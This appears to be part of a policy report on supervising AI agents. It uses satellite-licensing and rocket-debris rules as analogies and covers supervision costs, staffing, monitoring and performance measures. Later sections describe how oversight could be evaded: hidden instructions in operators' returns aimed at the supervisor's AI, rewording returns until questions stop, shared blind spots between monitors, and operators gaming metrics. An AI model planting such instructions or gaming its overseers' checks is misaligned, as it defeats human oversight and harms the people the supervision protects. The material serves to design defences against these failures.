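SpaceX had objected that the proposal "grossly underestimates the costs" and overstated the benefits. It also points to its record. In 2024 it left 13 of 134 Falcon 9 upper stages in orbit after they delivered their satellites, and in 2025 only three of 165. United Launch Alliance, a competitor, told ProPublica that it disposes of its stages safely. ESA found that controlled re-entries of rocket bodies rose from 10% to over 65% in a decade, which supports the companies' case.

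Critics reply that too many stages are still left in orbit. Ewan Wright counts 41 that American companies abandoned there in three years, 33 of which are still up. Wright is a doctoral researcher at the University of British Columbia and a junior fellow at the Outer Space Institute, a nonprofit that supported the rule. Wright and colleagues estimated a 20% to 29% chance that falling rocket debris will kill at least one person in the next decade. Nobody has died this way, and ESA describes the risk to any one individual as extremely low. A rule for American launches would also have removed only part of the risk.

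SpaceX's record weakens its argument about cost, because a company that already removes 98% of its upper stages would have little left to pay for, unless the paperwork and the five-millimetre threshold were the expensive parts. Voluntary disposal is also less reliable than required disposal, because a company can skip it when a heavy cargo leaves no fuel to spare.

The objection about authority is stronger, because an agency shouldn't impose a duty that Congress never empowered it to impose. There is a similar doubt about who may supervise a refuelling craft. Only Congress can permanently settle the question of the agency's authority. For AI agents, a legislature should state from the start that the supervisor may set conditions on what happens after release. The upper-stage proposal lasted almost 28 months without producing a rule, long enough for an agent updated every fortnight to go through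 about 60 versions.

### What it costs to keep checking

A supervisor with clear powers still needs staff. The UK Space Agency's *Guidance on Satellite Licence Fees* (2021) breaks down the cost of licensing a satellite, including monitoring it in orbit.

| Selected costs | First licence | Each identical licence after it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' assessment | £5,650 | £390 |
| Handling the application | £17,120 | £780 |
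| Monitoring and compliance in orbit | £2,010 | £1,730 |
| Total, including costs not listed here | £29,600 | £4,700 |

The total cost of a licence falls by 84% after the first, because officials don't have to assess the same design twice. The cost of monitoring falls by only 14%, because each satellite still needs its own regular assessment, anywhere from monthly to yearly. Monitoring therefore grows from 7% of the cost of a first licence to 37% of the cost of a later one. But that 37% is only £1,730, or about £350 a year over five years in orbit, which pays for perhaps one day of an official's time each year.

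Operators paid a flat £6,500 per licence, less than a quarter of what the first licence cost the agency. Those that applied for at least 100 identical licences in a year got a partial refund, but lost it if the satellites turned out to have systematic faults, since faulty satellites need more monitoring. Charging more for systems that need more monitoring is sensible for agents too, although a company might hide faults to keep its refund.

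Operators pay the charge when they apply, and it was still £6,500 when the CAA (2024) published its own price list. A grant from the transport ministry supports the CAA's space work for 2025/26, according to a letter from the chair of the government's Regulatory Innovation Office. The letter also says the CAA has committed to publishing measures of its licensing performance. The CAA's *Letter from the Chief Executive of the Civil Aviation Authority* adds that the regulator is still building up its monitoring and inspection work and exploring new computer systems for it. Companies will benefit from knowing how long a licence takes, but if a regulator publishes figures only on licensing, its managers will be tempted to move staff from monitoring to licensing.

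The cost of supervising agents depends mostly on how many need individual attention. The invented figures below are for a country with 5,000 operators above the registration threshold and 200 agents that need an individual licence.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks of logs | 5% of registered operators, 20 hours each | 5,000 |
| Urgent incident reports | 5,000 reports, one hour each | 5,000 |
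| Licensed agents | 200 agents, 80 hours each | 16,000 |
| Test pages, warnings and analysis of returns | Two or three people | 4,000 |
| Total | | 30,000 |

This work would take about 18 full-time officials. Each would cost $150,000 a year including overheads, or $90 per hour worked, for a total of $2.7 million a year. A serious investigation would cost extra. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of AI services alone.

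If operators paid for the supervision hours they used, they would pay $7,200 a year for each licensed agent, and each registered operator would pay about $250. Firms whose agents stayed within a class permission would pay nothing. Britain already has a model for this in aviation, where industry charges help fund safety oversight, according to the CAA's *UK Civil Aviation Authority launches consultation on charges for 2026/27*.

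Taxpayers could pay instead, which would spare small firms and keep the supervisor from depending on the companies it inspects. But a government can cut a grant whenever it has other priorities. A yearly charge suits continuing supervision better than an application fee, which mainly pays for deciding whether to let an operator start. The legislature should set the rates, and the supervisor should not be able to increase its budget by licensing more agents. Large developers and hosts could pay a separate levy for major investigations, since few other companies could afford it.

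Money may not be enough to attract the right people. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, had 125 staff in late 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy analysts. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for these models wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit alone and 200 working on the AI Act as a whole.

| Employer | Base pay for senior technical staff |
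|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, and sometimes over $724,000 |

The AI Office can't match the companies, but it could come closer to the British institute. It recruits slowly and faces pressure to balance the number of staff from each member state. It also has no clear plan for getting the computing power it needs to test models, whereas the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers. On these figures, a budget of $150,000 per official would pay for a capable inspector but not for a leading researcher.

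### Information that goes out of date

Good staff also need current information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that EU supervision depends too much on what companies report before release. A developer must notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for the stricter rules on very capable models. Under the voluntary code, it then files a safety framework and, normally by the time of release, a report on the model. The supplier of a high-risk system will have to enter it in an EU database before selling it. These documents may be accurate when filed but leave out what an agent does once users have connected it to their tools and data. Companies must update some of them, but periodic reports are generally enough.

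After a system is released, the Act lets authorities inspect premises without notice, demand documents and, under certain conditions, see source code. They also receive reports of serious incidents and complaints from the public. But the supplier of a high-risk system doesn't have to send them the results of its own investigation into an incident, and an inspection helps only if something prompts officials to carry it out. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore want regulators to keep track of how agents behave, and suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report.

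Reed and colleagues go further, arguing that reviewers need access to logs and test results while an agent is running, a clear way to raise problems and possibly the power to suspend the agent. Only automated tools could do this work fast enough. Microsoft funded the research and might sell such tools, but the argument holds regardless, since people can't read millions of actions a day.

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, recommends that the regulator consider building an "agentic supervisory model". Its AI tools would sort companies' submissions, compare the evidence with the rules and draft requests for more information. They would also monitor results across many companies in near real time to find problems that no single company could see.

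Pooling failure data from many companies can reveal a change that each company would probably miss on its own. Suppose 500 companies use the same model to make payments, and each makes 1,000 payments a month, of which about 10 normally fail. An update raises the number to 11. One company can't notice the difference, because its monthly count varies by about three in either direction by chance. Across all 500, failures rise from about 5,000 to 5,500, while chance alone would usually move the total by about 70. A regulator with the pooled data would see within a month that something had changed, though it would still have to find the cause.

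Mills would let the regulator's AI recommend an action or prepare one for an official to approve, but not act on its own while officials watch. Officials would decide on intervention and enforcement. The regulator's board has not yet decided whether to adopt the idea, which also depends on firms supplying good data in a standard format. Mills expects small firms to need simpler systems and more time. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* suggests that the most pressing issue may be whether supervisory capacity can keep pace.

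Near-real-time supervision suits finance because regulators there already receive a lot of structured data, and a fault can spread through many companies in a day. Outside finance, only agents that move large sums, such as payroll agents, would justify it.

### When a supervisor relies on the AI it supervises

A supervisor that uses AI will probably rent it from one of the few companies whose models also run the agents, so its monitor may share weaknesses with the operator's. Suppose agents take 1,000 harmful actions and the operator's monitor misses 5% of them, or 50. If the supervisor's monitor also misses 5% but makes unrelated mistakes, it will miss only two or three of those 50. If it runs on the same model with similar instructions, it could miss all of them. The overlap will usually be in between, and the supervisor should measure it by testing both monitors on the same known cases.

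A developer could also influence an investigation of its own model if the supervisor used one of that developer's models to carry it out. The developer might change or retire the model the supervisor was using, even without bad intent, since developers replace models regularly. It might also learn from the supervisor's requests what the officials suspected. A supervisor should therefore avoid using a company's model to investigate that company. It could keep a second supplier under contract, or run a downloaded model on its own computers, even if that model was less capable.

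Reed and colleagues suggest a more drastic reliance on providers. They think only the staff of the major AI providers may have the expertise to identify risks across a whole industry, so the law might require the providers to do the analysis. Providers understand their models best, and a legal duty would be better than leaving their knowledge unused, but a provider would then help decide whether its own product endangered the industry. The supervisor could accept the provider's analysis as evidence and have an outside evaluator repeat at least the parts that affect the provider's sales.

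An operator's AI may draft the half-yearly return that the supervisor's AI reads. If the operator can see which returns lead to questions, it can adjust the wording until the questions stop, without fixing anything. A return could also contain hidden instructions to the supervisor's model, like those on the dishonest seller's product page. The supervisor should rely on numbers it can compare with outside records and treat any free text as untrusted.

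Officials who approve one sensible recommendation after another may stop reading them. The supervisor can test for this by mixing in a few recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the officials reject. Officials should also examine a random sample of cases without AI help, and operators should do the same with their own logs.

These precautions cost money, but it is still better for a supervisor to use AI to decide what people should look at than to use no AI at all, as long as some of their work doesn't depend on what the AI selects. Without AI, the supervisor would be independent of the developers, but it could examine only a tiny share of what agents do.

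### Five measures for an agent regime

A government should choose how to measure the supervision before it starts, because a supervisor that chooses afterwards will favour measures that make it look good. The government also needs to define the measures so that nobody can improve a figure by checking less thoroughly or by changing what is counted.

The supervisor can estimate coverage from sources other than the register. If card companies, hosts and victims lead it to 200 operators above the threshold, and 150 of them are on the register, coverage is about 75%. The true figure is probably lower, because an operator that avoids the register may also hide from these other sources.

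Detection time has the same flaw as published incident rates, since a company that searches harder can look worse. Anthropic's average rose when it found its seven-month-old intrusion. Reed and colleagues note that companies may prefer not to know, since careful monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can use against them. Instead of relying on companies' figures, the supervisor can measure detection time with its own test pages, because it knows exactly when an agent read each one. If a company still hasn't noticed a month after its agent read a test page, its monitoring has a problem, regardless of the detection times it reports.

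The supervisor can use the dummy-supplier test to measure how long an operator takes to stop an agent, but without warning the operator. If the supervisor refused to review reports periodically, as the FCC did, it could verify almost nothing and still describe its operators as compliant. It should check reports chosen at random and publish how many it checked and how many were wrong.

The supervisor can infer retirement from inactivity, as ESA does, instead of waiting for an announcement. An agent that has done nothing for 90 days would count as retired unless its operator explained why it was idle, as a school might over the summer break. The supervisor should separately report agents that expire automatically, for the same reason that ESA separates satellites that fall out of orbit on their own.

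All five figures could improve while agents did more harm, for instance because there were many more agents. The supervisor should therefore publish the figures alongside the losses that outsiders suffered. The thresholds in the table are starting points for an ordinary registered operator, and a licensed agent in a hospital would need stricter ones.

| Measure | Sign of failure | How someone could game it |
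|---|---|---|
| Coverage: share of operators found through outside sources that are on the register | Below 90%, or serious incidents keep leading to unregistered operators | An operator divides its agents among several companies to stay below the threshold; the supervisor searches only in industries where most firms register |
| Detection time: from the event to its discovery, for the typical case and the slowest tenth | The slowest tenth take more than a month, or victims discover more incidents than operators do | An operator stops searching old logs, or counts from the first alert instead of the event |
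| Time to stop: from the order to the last effect that an outsider sees | Any new action more than a minute after the order, or a scheduled job that runs the next day | Staff prepare for a test they know about; the operator counts until its own screen shows "stopped" |
| Share of reports verified: returns compared with logs and outside records, and how many were accurate | The supervisor checks fewer than 5%, or more than one in 20 of those it checks has a serious error | The supervisor picks short, simple returns; operators take care only over the figures it usually checks |
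| Share of agents retired cleanly: inactive agents with no working credentials, scheduled jobs or unexplained charges | Below 95% among agents whose access does not expire automatically | An operator has an unused agent run a trivial task every few weeks so that it appears active, or deletes the agent but keeps its keys |
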